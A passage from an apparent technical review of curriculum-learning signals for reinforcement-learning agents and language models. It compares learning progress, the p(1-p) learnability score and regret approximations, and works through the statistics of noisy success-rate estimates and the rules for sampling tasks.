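Their second proof does not use the parameters. After a success, the agent's success probability p moves a fraction α of the way to p*, and after a failure it moves a smaller fraction β. With α = 1 and β = 0, the expected gain is p(p* − p), which is the score they propose. Since nobody knows p* in advance, they set it to 1 for every task in their experiments, which gives p(1 − p).

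The peak at one half depends on failures teaching the agent nothing. If a failure teaches a quarter as much as a success, the second formula peaks at p = 1/3 (again with p* = 1). If a failure teaches half as much, the best task is the hardest one. Both proofs also assume that practising one task doesn't affect any other, and Tzannetos and colleagues leave related tasks to future work. Their theory supports p(1−p) as an estimate of what the agent will gain on the task it practises, but doesn't cover the value of a task that makes others learnable.

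### Mastered tasks with a low ceiling

A task can remain at intermediate difficulty after an agent has stopped making progress on it, as in an example from Kanitscheider and colleagues. In Minecraft, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If 20% of episodes start there, its success probability can never exceed 0.2. Once it collects the planks at every opportunity, it has nothing left to learn, but several of the signals still select the task for practice.

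| Signal | Score for the mastered task | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 |
| Success-rate band, 0.1 to 0.9 | inside the band | inside the band |
| Learnability score, p(1−p) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute advantage | 0.8 | 1 |
| Score with a known ceiling, p(p* − p) | 0 | 0.25 |
| True regret, p* − p | 0 | 1 |

The learnability score of 0.16 is well above the 0.09 of an ordinary task that the agent has just begun to solve one time in ten. A curriculum based on learnability would therefore run more rollouts on the planks than on the task where practice helps. Kanitscheider and colleagues add that random events during an episode can impose the same kind of ceiling as a random start.

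Tzannetos and colleagues' full score handles the planks task correctly, but only if someone supplies p* = 0.2. They acknowledge that setting p* to 1 may lead to poor choices when the true ceilings are low, and suggest estimating p* from the agent's best rollouts. This may not help when rewards are simply right or wrong, because the best rollouts of the planks task are the ones that started in a jungle, and they all score 1, so the estimate would be 1 instead of 0.2.

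How often ceilings cause trouble depends on what counts as one task. If every starting position is a separate task, the planks task splits into jungle starts with p = 1 and other starts with p = 0, and the learnability score, p(1−p), is 0 for both. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic environments, where a success rate between 0 and 1 reflects the agent's own inconsistency. A single mathematics question also has no random start, but the problem returns if a curriculum calculates the score from the average success rate of a whole category. If the agent has mastered half the problems in a category and cannot solve the rest, the category gets the maximum score of 0.25.

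### Regret and lucky successes

For a right-or-wrong task, regret is p* − p. It correctly gives the mastered planks task a score of 0. However, it gives the highest possible score to a perfectly solvable task that the agent has never solved, even though practice on that task may provide no reward signal. Calculating regret also requires knowing p*, the success rate of an optimal agent.

Regret is popular in unsupervised environment design, a field in which a program generates the levels an agent trains on. Because true regret is rarely available, researchers there approximate it with the help of a value function, a network that predicts the agent's return from what it currently observes. Two approximations are common:

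Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) = average over the episode of (highest return so far on this level − predicted return)

positive value loss (PVL) = average over the episode of max(advantage estimate, 0)

The advantage estimate in PVL measures how much better the rest of the episode went than the value function predicted.

If a chest contains a diamond in 1% of episodes and an agent already opens it every time, the agent's true regret is 0. But after the first diamond, the highest return so far stays at 1 while the predicted return settles at 0.01, so MaxMC stays at 0.99 however long the agent practises. PVL does better, with a score of about 0.01. In a one-step episode with an accurate prediction, a success has probability p and exceeds the prediction by 1−p, while failures count as 0, so the average is p(1−p). This is the same as the learnability score, so PVL fails on the jungle planks for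 the same reason that score does.

Exact regret can also stay high when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose a level has two identical doors and the agent cannot see which one leads to the goal. A policy designed for that level always picks the right door, but the agent can only guess, so its regret never falls below 0.5. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) call this problem "regret stagnation" in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The learnability score has the same problem because it is highest at p = 0.5, whereas learning progress is zero.

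### What the approximations select in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested the regret approximations MaxMC and PVL in JaxNav, a simulated environment in which a robot uses laser range readings to drive around obstacles to a goal. They took an agent trained with MaxMC, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates p from 0 to 1, and calculated each level's scores. On solvable levels, regret is roughly 1−p, so a good approximation should fall as the success rate rises. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with p(1−p). PVL had a weak correlation with p(1−p), but it was so noisy that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as levels it solved half the time. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the value function to make good predictions.

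They conclude that the approximations track success rate rather than regret. They report only a slight correlation for MaxMC, and the levels that the methods stored for training are stronger evidence. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels and keeps the high-scoring ones, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. The table shows averages over training.

| Method and score | Mean success rate on chosen levels | Mean p(1−p) |
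|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Selection by p(1−p) | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The last row is their own method, Sampling for Learnability. In JaxNav, it runs the current policy on 5,000 new random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest p(1−p), trains on those for 50 updates and then starts again. It beat uniform sampling and the regret-based methods in all four environments they tried: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four, the mazes of Minigrid, and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules change from task to task. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success over 10,000 solvable test levels, but they differed on the levels each handled worst.

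Regret itself did well when it could be calculated. In single-robot JaxNav, an agent trained only on solvable levels, using 1−p as the score, matched the one trained with p(1−p). Without the restriction to solvable levels, 1−p did badly because it is highest for impossible levels.

They also varied the shape of the score. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than p(1−p), but it still beat the regret-based methods in both JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. Moving the peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better, and moving it to 0.99 worked poorly. These experiments show that p(1−p) is better than poor estimates of regret, but none of them included learning progress, so they don't show whether it is better than measuring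 change.

Later results are more mixed. In Minigrid, where Monette and colleagues could calculate true regret, choosing levels by regret produced the most robust agents. In XLand-Minigrid, their method beat earlier ones only when it used the learnability score. They also extended that score beyond right-or-wrong rewards by using the standard deviation of the returns on a level. Because returns sometimes varied widely on levels where the agent did very badly, they multiplied the standard deviation by a bell curve that favours levels with typical returns.

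In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the approximation. They broke regret into parts and argued that PVL covers only errors in the value function, so they added the error of a second network that predicts the agent's next observation. In unfamiliar mazes, their agent's solve rate was 22% higher than with ACCEL after the same number of updates, though training took 6% longer. Part of the improvement came from also favouring tasks whose practice helps with other tasks. In environments with random events, the prediction term may bring back the noisy TV problem, because it measures the size of the error and not its decline.

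### Does measuring change add anything?

Pappalardo and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained agents on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds, and varied only how the curriculum distributed practice. Over five runs, absolute learning progress led to higher average success than either a success-rate band or uniform sampling. This held for an agent limited to basic actions and for one that could use its learned skills as subroutines. Some Craftax goals probably have ceilings, as the jungle planks do, but the experiment doesn't show whether this explains the result. The comparison did not include p(1−p).

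An earlier comparison had the opposite result. Tzannetos and colleagues tested a curriculum that favoured tasks whose predicted return had just risen, using 100 tasks in which the agent steers a point through a gate and 24,000 grid puzzles. After a million training steps, agents trained with it reached success rates of 0.46 on the gate tasks and 0.50 on the puzzles. The p(1−p) curriculum, using the same kind of predictions, reached 0.71 on both, and uniform sampling reached 0.36 and 0.64. The margins of error on the gate tasks were wide, but on the puzzles the curriculum based on rising returns clearly did worse than uniform sampling. However, it was a weak version of learning progress, because it compared consecutive outputs of a value function without smoothing and didn't measure success rates.

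Zhou and colleagues tested whether the change in a model's success rate provides information that the success rate alone does not. They briefly trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on a small sample of problems and measured its success on every problem before and after. They then sorted the problems into three groups by starting success rate and split each group in half by how much the model improved on them. The two halves had almost identical average starting success rates, so p(1−p) could not have distinguished them.

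Training on the half with larger improvements gave better results in all six comparisons, three with mathematics problems and three with logic puzzles. The gap was largest for mathematics problems that the model almost never solved at first, where the best benchmark accuracy was 43.4% with the high-improvement half and 33.8% with the other. For problems that started at a success rate of about 0.68, the gap was only 1.1 percentage points (39.8% against 38.7%).

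Starting success rate is simpler to measure than improvement and was nearly as useful for setting sampling weights. On mathematics, weights based on starting success rate alone led to 40.8% accuracy and weights based on improvement alone to 40.9%, compared with 39.7% for uniform sampling and 41.1% for both combined. On logic, starting success rate did slightly better. With two runs per method, the differences between the two kinds of weights are too small to show which is better.

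### Measuring once or twice

The best argument for the simpler scores is that they need one measurement of the agent's performance, whereas learning progress needs two. The difference between two noisy success rates is also noisier than either of them. Measuring a hundred fixed tasks twice is practical, but Rutherford and colleagues' method examines thousands of new levels each time and discards nearly all of them. To measure progress instead, it would have to keep those levels and run the agent on them again after more training. In language-model training, the answers that produce the update also supply the success rate, so calculating p(1−p) for problems in the current batch requires no extra answers. Progress is harder to measure because the model may not see the same problem again until much later, when the earlier measurement is out of date.

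Even a single snapshot can take a lot of computation. Rutherford and colleagues limited the overhead by running up to 25,000 copies of an environment in parallel. Training took 46 minutes with one robot, compared with 42 for uniform sampling, and about 25 hours with four robots, compared with 18 for ACCEL. The overhead was much larger for Tzannetos and colleagues when they measured success rates with fresh rollouts, which raised total environment steps on the gate tasks from 1 million to 17.4 million. Using the value function's predictions instead avoided the extra steps, but success fell from 0.84 to 0.71.

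A success rate measured once also goes out of date. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked the success rates of individual problems while GRPO trained a language model. Of the problems that started with success rates between 0.375 and 0.625, 59% were still in that range after 100 training steps and 27% after 1,000. Sampling error accounts for some of this movement, and the ranking of problems by difficulty changed much less, with a correlation of 0.84 between the initial ranking and the ranking at step 1,000. A curriculum that relies on such a range therefore has to keep measuring success rates. If it measures the same tasks each time, it already has the two success rates it needs to calculate learning progress.

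## Estimating progress from noisy successes

Suppose an agent obtains stone in 30% of its attempts and is no longer improving. Eight rollouts will contain at most one success about a quarter of the time, and four or more about a fifth of the time. The measured success rate can therefore move from 0.125 at one checkpoint to 0.5 at the next without any learning. A curriculum based on progress has to separate real changes from this noise using only a few rollouts per task.

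### How many rollouts a change takes

A single rollout of a task with success probability p has variance p(1−p), so a success rate from n rollouts has variance p(1−p)/n. When two independent success rates are subtracted, their variances add. The typical size of the error in the difference, its standard error, is therefore:

standard error = √(2p(1−p) / n)

A common rule of thumb treats a change as real if it exceeds two standard errors. For a rise of 0.05 near p = 0.3, p(1−p) is 0.21, and the number of rollouts per snapshot follows from:

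2 × √(0.42 / n) = 0.05, so n ≈ 670

The two snapshots together need about 1,340 rollouts for one task, or 134,000 for a set of 100. Even then, noise will keep the measured rise below two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the rise 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many rollouts. With only eight rollouts per snapshot, the success rate would have to rise by 0.46 to reach two standard errors.

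The stone pickaxe in the earlier example went from 4 successes in 50 to 13 in 50. That rise of 0.18 is about 2.5 standard errors, which is good evidence of progress when considering a single task. But a curriculum involves many tasks, and among 100 unchanging tasks with similar success rates, one or two would show a change that large by chance.

A curriculum can choose tasks using weaker evidence than a statistical test requires, because a wrong choice wastes only some rollouts and the next measurement may correct it. Noise still matters because every task that looks promising by chance takes practice away from one that is improving.

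### How far apart to take the snapshots

A longer gap between snapshots gives the real change more time to grow, while the noise stays the same size. But the older snapshot then comes from a time when the agent may have been learning at a different speed. Kanitscheider and colleagues derived the gap that best balances these two effects.

They define learning progress as a slope, the change in success probability per training step at the present moment. Write μ(t) for the true success probability, μ′ for its slope and μ″ for the rate at which the slope itself is changing. The estimate from two snapshots Δt steps apart is:

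estimated slope = (p̂(t) − p̂(t − Δt)) / Δt

The first source of error is sampling noise. If σ² is the variance of one rollout, averaged over the two snapshots, the numerator has variance 2σ²/n. Dividing by Δt divides the variance by Δt²:

variance = 2σ² / (nΔt²)

The second source is bias, an error that would remain even with unlimited rollouts. For a short gap, the earlier success probability is approximately:

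μ(t − Δt) ≈ μ(t) − μ′Δt + ½μ″Δt²

Substituting this into the estimate gives an average of μ′ − ½μ″Δt. When learning is speeding up, the estimate is too low, because it includes a period when the agent was learning more slowly. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

err² = 2σ² / (nΔt²) + ¼μ″²Δt²

The first term shrinks as the gap grows, and the second one increases. Setting the derivative with respect to Δt to zero gives the best gap:

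best Δt = (8σ² / (nμ″²))^¼

This example uses σ² = 0.21, which corresponds to p = 0.3, and μ″ = 10⁻⁶ per step², which means that progress per 100 steps grows by 0.01 every 100 steps. The best gap between snapshots is about 300 steps with 200 rollouts per snapshot and about 680 steps with eight. The table gives the typical error for several gaps, in units of success probability per 100 steps.

| Gap between snapshots | Error with 200 rollouts | Error with 8 rollouts |
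|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| 300 steps | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| 680 steps | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.050 | 0.055 |

If the true success rate on a task rises by 0.05 per 100 steps, 200 rollouts are enough to estimate that slope to within about 40% at the best gap. With eight rollouts, the error is about as large as the slope.

At the best gap, the error is proportional to the gap, which is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of rollouts per snapshot. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many rollouts per snapshot.

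In practice nobody knows μ″, which differs between tasks and changes during training. When success rises in a straight line, μ″ is zero and a longer gap is always better. The formula also leaves out higher-order terms, which matter when the gap is long compared with the time the agent takes to learn the task. The formula is mainly useful for showing why a gap that suits 200 rollouts is far too short for eight rollouts.

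### Moving averages and their lag

Two snapshots ignore all the rollouts in between. An exponential moving average, like the one in Matiisen and colleagues' Online teacher, uses them:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new success rate

A β closer to 1 makes the average smoother but slower to respond. *When and How Does Muon Precondition* (2026), a paper about an algorithm for training neural networks, derives this trade-off for a signal that rises steadily. The average lags the true value by β/(1−β) measurements, and its variance is (1−β)/(1+β) times that of a single measurement. With β = 0.9, the lag is nine measurements and the variance falls to one-nineteenth.

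Kanitscheider and colleagues use two averages. The first, p_fast, smooths the measured success rates. The second, p_slow, smooths p_fast again with the same β, and the difference between them is the estimate:

estimated progress = p_fast − p_slow

During a steady rise with β = 0.9, p_fast lags the true success rate by nine measurements and p_slow lags it by 18, so their difference equals the rise in success rate over nine measurements. With eight rollouts per measurement near p = 0.3, the standard error of this difference is about 0.025, compared with 0.23 for the difference between two snapshots of eight rollouts each. A steady rise of 0.05 over nine measurements is therefore two standard errors above zero. The extra precision comes from older rollouts, so it's available only if the success rate has been rising at that pace for several times that many measurements.

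Averaging delays the estimate, both when progress starts and when it stops. Suppose the agent's success probability on a task suddenly jumps from 0 to 0.5. After one measurement, the estimate of progress is only 0.045. It peaks at 0.17 after nine or ten measurements and is still 0.06 after 30, although the agent has learned nothing since the jump. Kanitscheider and colleagues set the time scale of the averages to 1,250 optimisation steps in their Minecraft experiment. If this is the time constant of each average, the estimate peaks about 1,250 steps after a sudden jump. They partly offset the delay by giving extra weight to tasks with low success rates.

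Syllabus' *Learning Progress* module, part of an open-source library of curricula, implements this method and samples tasks by the size of the difference, whatever its sign. Another design runs a fast and a slow average side by side on the same observations. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) calculates how the gap between two such averages behaves after a sudden change. If r is the ratio of their speeds, the gap peaks at this share of the change:

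r^(−1/(r−1)) × (1 − 1/r)

For r = 10 this is 0.70, about twice the peak from smoothing twice with the same β. But the gap closes only as fast as the slow average catches up, so a finished task keeps a high score for a long time when r is large.

Some of Matiisen and colleagues' teacher algorithms instead fit a straight line to a series of scores. With ten evenly spaced measurements, the fitted change from first to last has about half the variance of the difference between the first and last scores alone. But it uses five times as many rollouts, and dividing those equally between the first and last measurements would more than halve the variance again. Fitting a line is still sensible when the measurements come from training rollouts, because the middle measurements then require no extra rollouts.

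### Tasks the agent seldom practises

If a curriculum measures success only during training, its estimates for rarely selected tasks are old. Pappalardo and colleagues' basic curriculum draws 64 goals at each decision, 20% of them uniformly from all 256 goals. A goal with no measured progress is therefore drawn about once every 20 decisions. If its score were a moving average with β = 0.9, updated only when the goal was drawn, the score would lag by nine measurements, or about 180 decisions.

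A curriculum tends to correct a stale estimate of learning progress only if the estimate is too high, because it then selects the task and soon obtains new measurements. If the estimate is too low, because the task has since become learnable or the agent has begun to forget it, the curriculum keeps neglecting the task and gets little evidence of the mistake.

Unequal intervals between measurements also make scores hard to compare. A rise of 0.1 since the last measurement is fast progress if that was ten decisions ago and slow progress if it was 200. A curriculum can handle this by recording when it took each measurement and dividing the change by the elapsed time.

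Pappalardo and colleagues point out that some methods avoid stale scores by retesting every task at each decision. With eight rollouts for each of their 256 goals, this would take 2,048 rollouts per decision, while training runs in 512 parallel environments. Later methods reduce the number of rollouts by predicting progress across related tasks.

### When noise counts as progress

Absolute learning progress has a further problem. When an agent isn't changing, the signed difference between two success rates averages zero over many repetitions. The absolute difference can't be negative, so its average is above zero. For noise that roughly follows a bell curve, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error:

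expected absolute progress with no real change ≈ 0.8 × √(2p(1−p) / n)

At p = 0.5 and n = 8, this is 0.2, so an agent that has learned nothing appears, on average, to have made substantial progress.

| Success probability | 8 rollouts per snapshot | 50 rollouts | 200 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

This false progress is proportional to √(p(1−p)), as is the mean absolute advantage, so it ranks tasks whose success rate p isn't changing in the same order as the learnability score p(1−p). With few rollouts, absolute learning progress becomes a measure of how close a task is to intermediate difficulty.

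Real progress has little influence on the score when each snapshot has few rollouts. With eight, a true rise of 0.05 near p = 0.3 increases the expected score only from 0.183 to 0.187. With 200, the same rise increases it from 0.037 to 0.056.

On the mastered jungle planks, the agent's success probability is stuck at 0.2, so its true learning progress is zero. With eight rollouts per snapshot, its estimated absolute progress is still about 0.16 on average, compared with about 0.13 for a task that has really improved from 0.075 to 0.125. The curriculum would therefore favour the planks, even though measuring change was supposed to stop it from favouring tasks on which the agent isn't improving.

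Counting falls as zero halves the false progress but leaves its shape the same. It works better to smooth the success rates first and take the absolute value last, so that random rises and falls can cancel. With the two moving averages described above, using β = 0.9 and eight rollouts per measurement, this reduces the false progress at p = 0.5 from 0.20 to about 0.02. A curriculum can also subtract the expected noise from each score, which corrects the average but leaves individual scores just as scattered.

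Because of this bias, a curriculum based on absolute progress with only a few rollouts per measurement may beat uniform sampling by selecting tasks of intermediate difficulty rather than tasks on which the agent is improving. Comparing it with a curriculum based on p(1−p) would help to separate the two explanations.

### Difficulty labels for language models

Language-model training often uses 8 or 16 rollouts per problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies how reliably such small samples identify hard problems. It re-examines a claim by Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao (2026) that some problems are "unlearnable" in RLVR, meaning that the model occasionally solves them but hardly improves on them with training.

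Chakma and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1,023 mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. They did this five times with different random seeds. A problem counted as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts.

To measure reliability, they compared the sets of hard problems from two independent evaluations. They defined agreement as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each evaluation labels 100 problems as hard and 77 are in both sets, agreement is 77/123, or 0.63.

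Chakma and colleagues calculate the same agreement for eight rollouts per problem. With 16 rollouts it is 0.73. Agreement of 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, and 0.90 takes a projected 242. The last figure is extrapolated from data with 128 rollouts per problem, and they advise against relying on it without direct measurements.

The calculation starts from an estimate of how true success probabilities are distributed across the problems. For each probability, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a problem receives a given label. With eight rollouts, a problem counts as hard only if every attempt fails, because even one success gives a measured success rate of 12.5%. A problem with a true success probability of 0.1 fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, and one at 0.2 fails them all 17% of the time, so the labels for such problems depend heavily on luck.

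To test the calculation, the researchers predicted agreement of 0.81 for 40 rollouts and 0.84 for 64 before collecting the data. They measured 0.85 and 0.87. With 32 rollouts per problem, two evaluations of the same model agreed at 0.80, while models from different training runs agreed at 0.75, so sampling alone reproduced about four-fifths of the disagreement between runs.

More rollouts don't always improve agreement. It is slightly lower with 19 rollouts than with ten, because the 10% rule allows only one success in both cases, which makes the effective threshold much stricter with 19. A single estimate from 128 rollouts gave agreement of 0.88, but splitting them into four groups of 32 and requiring every group to label the problem as hard gave 0.79. As with absolute progress, it is better to average before applying the threshold.

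### The "unlearnable" problems improve

Chakma and colleagues found that success rates on problems labelled "unlearnable" do improve with training. On average, the success rate on these 156 problems rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for the group labelled learnable and 0.380 for the easy group. The slope was positive in all five runs. In separate tests with 256 rollouts per problem, success on the "unlearnable" group rose by 0.12 to 0.13 over 120 steps.

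This slow improvement is easy to miss on a single problem. Each problem came up about seven times during a run, with eight rollouts each time. At a success probability of around 0.1, the standard error of one problem's slope is roughly 0.12 per 100 steps, nearly three times the average slope of the group. Averaging over 156 problems reduces the standard error to about 0.01, which is small enough to detect the trend. A curriculum may therefore be able to measure progress on a group of problems even when it can't on any single one.

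A lack of successes is also only weak evidence that a problem is impossible. The procedure for identifying "unlearnable" problems leaves out any problem that never earned a reward in training. This excluded 218 problems, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts at each.

Sampling noise also explained part of the evidence about why these problems improve slowly. Yulin Chen and colleagues found that gradients from different "unlearnable" problems were less similar to one another than gradients from easy ones. But hard problems produce fewer correct answers to average over, which makes their gradients noisier and therefore less similar. When Chakma and colleagues used the same number of correct answers for each problem, the ratio of similarity among easy problems to similarity among unlearnable ones fell from 2.3 to 1.5, and the remaining gap is still unexplained.

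### From labels to differences

Chakma and colleagues studied difficulty labels, which depend on whether one estimate is above or below a threshold. Learning progress is the difference between two estimates, so their rollout counts don't directly give the number a progress-based curriculum needs. That number can be calculated from the standard error formula. The table lists their agreement figures alongside the smallest rise in p that reaches two standard errors for a problem near p = 0.1.

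| Rollouts per measurement | Agreement between difficulty labels | Rise equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 242 | 0.90 (projected) | 0.05 |

The "unlearnable" problems gained about 0.125 over the whole run. Detecting a gain of that size on one problem takes about 46 rollouts at the start and 46 at the end. But a curriculum has to measure progress during training. If the gain were spread evenly over the run, it would be about 0.02 every 20 steps, and detecting that would take roughly 1,700 rollouts per snapshot.

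Progress is also hard to measure on some problems whose labels are very reliable. A problem that the model solves half the time will almost never be labeled hard, because that label requires at most one success in 16 rollouts. But its measured progress is noisier than that of a problem the model almost always or almost never solves.

Noisy measurements don't necessarily make training worse. Chakma and colleagues compared removing only the 218 hard problems flagged in all five runs with removing all 404 flagged in at least one. By their estimate, the second approach removed more than five times as much usable training signal. The resulting models scored 31.2% and 31.0%, respectively, on 500 new problems, and both scored 45.0% on another 2,000. The experiment was too small to rule out differences of about half a percentage point, but it showed no sign that which set was removed mattered much.

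They also tried stopping the evaluation of a problem once its label was reasonably certain. This reduced the average number of rollouts per problem from 32 to 20, and the labels agreed better with those from a much larger sample. Accuracy after training changed by less than 0.8 percentage points. All the training experiments used one small model and problems from one dataset. The number of rollouts needed for a given level of agreement also depends on how many problems lie near the threshold.

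### Signals with less noise

Testing both versions of the agent from the same starting conditions can reduce the noise. If both versions attempt the jungle planks task in the same 50 worlds, an agent that has mastered the task succeeds in the same ones each time, and measured progress is exactly zero. If each version got new worlds, the number of jungles would vary by chance. Using the same worlds requires control over the starting conditions, and usually rollouts reserved for testing.

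Another option is to replace the success rate with a measurement that provides more information per rollout. Graves and colleagues used changes in loss or network complexity because measuring the effect of each training example on the final objective is usually too expensive or impossible. Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2025), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, use the errors of the value function:

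score = ½ × average of (return − predicted return)²

The average covers every time step, so a single episode provides many measurements instead of one success or failure. The return at each step is usually estimated from the next reward and the value function's prediction of what follows, which reduces the noise further. Prediction error calculated this way is called temporal-difference (TD) error. Zhao and colleagues argue that it indicates how much the policy is changing on a task, because the predictions stabilize once the policy does.

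The score was tested on teams of agents that learn to cooperate. The curriculum chooses the team size, since some tasks are much easier with more agents. In Simple-Spread, for example, the agents have to cover a set of landmarks, and a large enough team can do this by moving at random. The curriculum first favours team sizes with high scores. Once average performance passes a threshold, it moves towards the size required by the target task.

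The table compares this method with two others. One follows the same two stages but favours team sizes with high returns. The other, ALP-GMM, favours large changes in return. The figures are average results on the target task over training, given as returns for the first two tasks and win rates for the StarCraft battles.

| Target task | TD error | Return | Change in return (ALP-GMM) |
|---|---|---|---|
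| Simple-Spread, 8 agents | 33.4 | 27.5 | 24.7 |
| XOR game, 20 agents | 143.1 | 141.5 | 104.8 |
| StarCraft, 5 against 5 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| StarCraft, 6 against 6 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| StarCraft, 7 against 7 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 8 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Training without a curriculum scored zero on all six tasks. Zhao and colleagues' method tied with ALP-GMM on the two smaller StarCraft battles and beat it by a small but statistically significant margin on the two larger ones. It did about as well as the other methods on two further tasks, where rewards were frequent.

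These results don't show how much of the advantage came from lower noise. ALP-GMM never moves towards the target team size, which may explain some of its weaker results. The return-based method does move towards the target, but it favours high returns rather than progress. Zhao and colleagues report that the TD-error score usually had a lower standard deviation than episode returns. However, the two quantities have different scales, and halving any score halves its standard deviation without making it more informative. Their calculation also compares scores across different team sizes, so the standard deviation includes real differences between tasks as well as noise.

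The larger difficulty is that TD error measures how wrong the predictions are now, not how much anything has changed. Like positive value loss, it can stay high on a mastered task. In a one-step episode with an accurate prediction, the score settles at ½p(1−p), half the learnability score. The jungle planks need not cause this problem, because a value function can predict the outcome if it observes whether the agent started in a jungle. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the value function had access to the full state of the environment during training. But even with the full state, a value function can't predict random events later in the episode, so a task with many such events keeps a high score after the agent has mastered it.

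## Turning estimates into a choice of task: the Minecraft experiment

Once every task has a progress score, a curriculum still needs a rule for how often to practise each one. It makes sense to spread practice over several tasks instead of putting it all into the highest-scoring one, because the scores are noisy and an agent forgets skills it stops practising. Kanitscheider and colleagues designed a sampling rule with both problems in mind and tested it on 107 Minecraft items, a much harder set of tasks than the mazes and robot arms of earlier work.

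### Greedy, proportional and Boltzmann rules

A greedy rule always practises the task with the highest score. Pappalardo and colleagues work out when this is the best choice. The scores must correctly rank the tasks by how much the next stretch of practice will improve performance on them, the tasks must be equally important, and practising one task must not affect the other tasks or later learning. Real scores are noisy, so a lucky run of successes on one task can lead the rule to practise only that task. Matiisen and colleagues reduced this risk by picking a random task a tenth of the time.

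A greedy rule also works poorly with large training batches. Pappalardo and colleagues train in 512 environments at once, and the rule would assign the same goal to all of them.

A proportional rule gives each task practice in proportion to its score, and usually reserves a share for uniform sampling. Colas and colleagues used a rule of this kind. If s(m) is the score of task m, N the number of tasks and u the uniform share, then:

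probability of task m = u/N + (1 − u) × s(m) / (sum of all scores)

Without the uniform share, a task with a score of zero would never come up, so its score could never change.

Some curricula raise the scores to a power before using this formula. A power of 0 gives uniform sampling, and a very high power almost always picks the highest-scoring task. Fournier and colleagues used the fourth power on their robot arm. Pappalardo and colleagues use the square root, so a task with twice the score of another is only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen. The square root is the more cautious choice when scores are noisy.

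Under a Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing each task is proportional to exp(s(m)/τ), where the constant τ is called the temperature. The choice is close to uniform when the temperature is high and close to greedy when it is low. Matiisen and colleagues offer this rule as an alternative to greedy choice with random exploration. The table shows the different rules applied to five tasks.

| Score | Greedy, 10% random | Proportional, 20% uniform | Boltzmann, τ = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 0.02 |
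|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92% | 44% | 33% | 61% |
| 0.09 | 2% | 40% | 30% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 8% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 12% | 0.4% |

The estimates for the top two tasks differ by 0.01, which is far smaller than the noise in most estimates. The greedy rule still treats the two tasks very differently, while the proportional and Boltzmann rules treat them almost alike.

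Those two rules differ in how they respond when learning slows down. If every score halves, the proportional probabilities stay the same. Under the Boltzmann rule with τ = 0.02, the top task's share falls from 61% to 49% and the weakest tasks gain. That shift is sensible if small scores are mostly noise, but somebody has to choose a temperature to suit the size of the scores, which changes during training. The proportional rule has no temperature to choose, but when all real progress has stopped, it still gives most of the practice to whichever tasks have the noisiest scores.

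### The rule used in Minecraft

Kanitscheider and colleagues start from two moving averages of each task's success rate, p_fast and p_slow. They turn these into sampling probabilities in four steps:

1. Apply a reweighting function f to both averages. The task's score is the absolute difference, | f(p_fast) − f(p_slow) |.
2. Convert the scores to z-scores, by subtracting the mean score of all tasks and dividing by the standard deviation.
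3. Pass each z-score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The curve reaches 0.5 at a z-score of 1.28, which 10% of values exceed in a normal distribution.
4. Divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The reweighting function is:

f(p) = (1 − c)p / (p + c(1 − 2p)), with c = 0.1

It is easier to understand in terms of odds. With c = 0.1, f multiplies the odds of success by nine. A success rate of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Nine times that is 1 to 1, so f(0.1) = 0.5. The function leaves 0 and 1 where they are and stretches the differences between low success rates at the expense of differences between high ones:

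f(0.2) − f(0.1) = 0.692 − 0.500 = 0.192

f(0.7) − f(0.6) = 0.955 − 0.931 = 0.024

A rise in success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore counts about eight times as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The function f magnifies small changes when the success rate is below 0.25 and shrinks them when it is above 0.25.

Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted the agent to learn as many tasks as possible rather than perfect a few. They say they care much more about a rise in success rate from 0.01% to 5% than about one from 95% to 99.99%. Under f, the first rise counts about 55 times as much as the second. They add that hard tasks produce few successes, so practising them more gives the agent more successes to learn from. The extra weight also compensates for the delay in the moving averages, because it raises a task's score early, while its success rate is still low. In principle, a task whose success rate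 isn't changing still scores zero, however low that rate.

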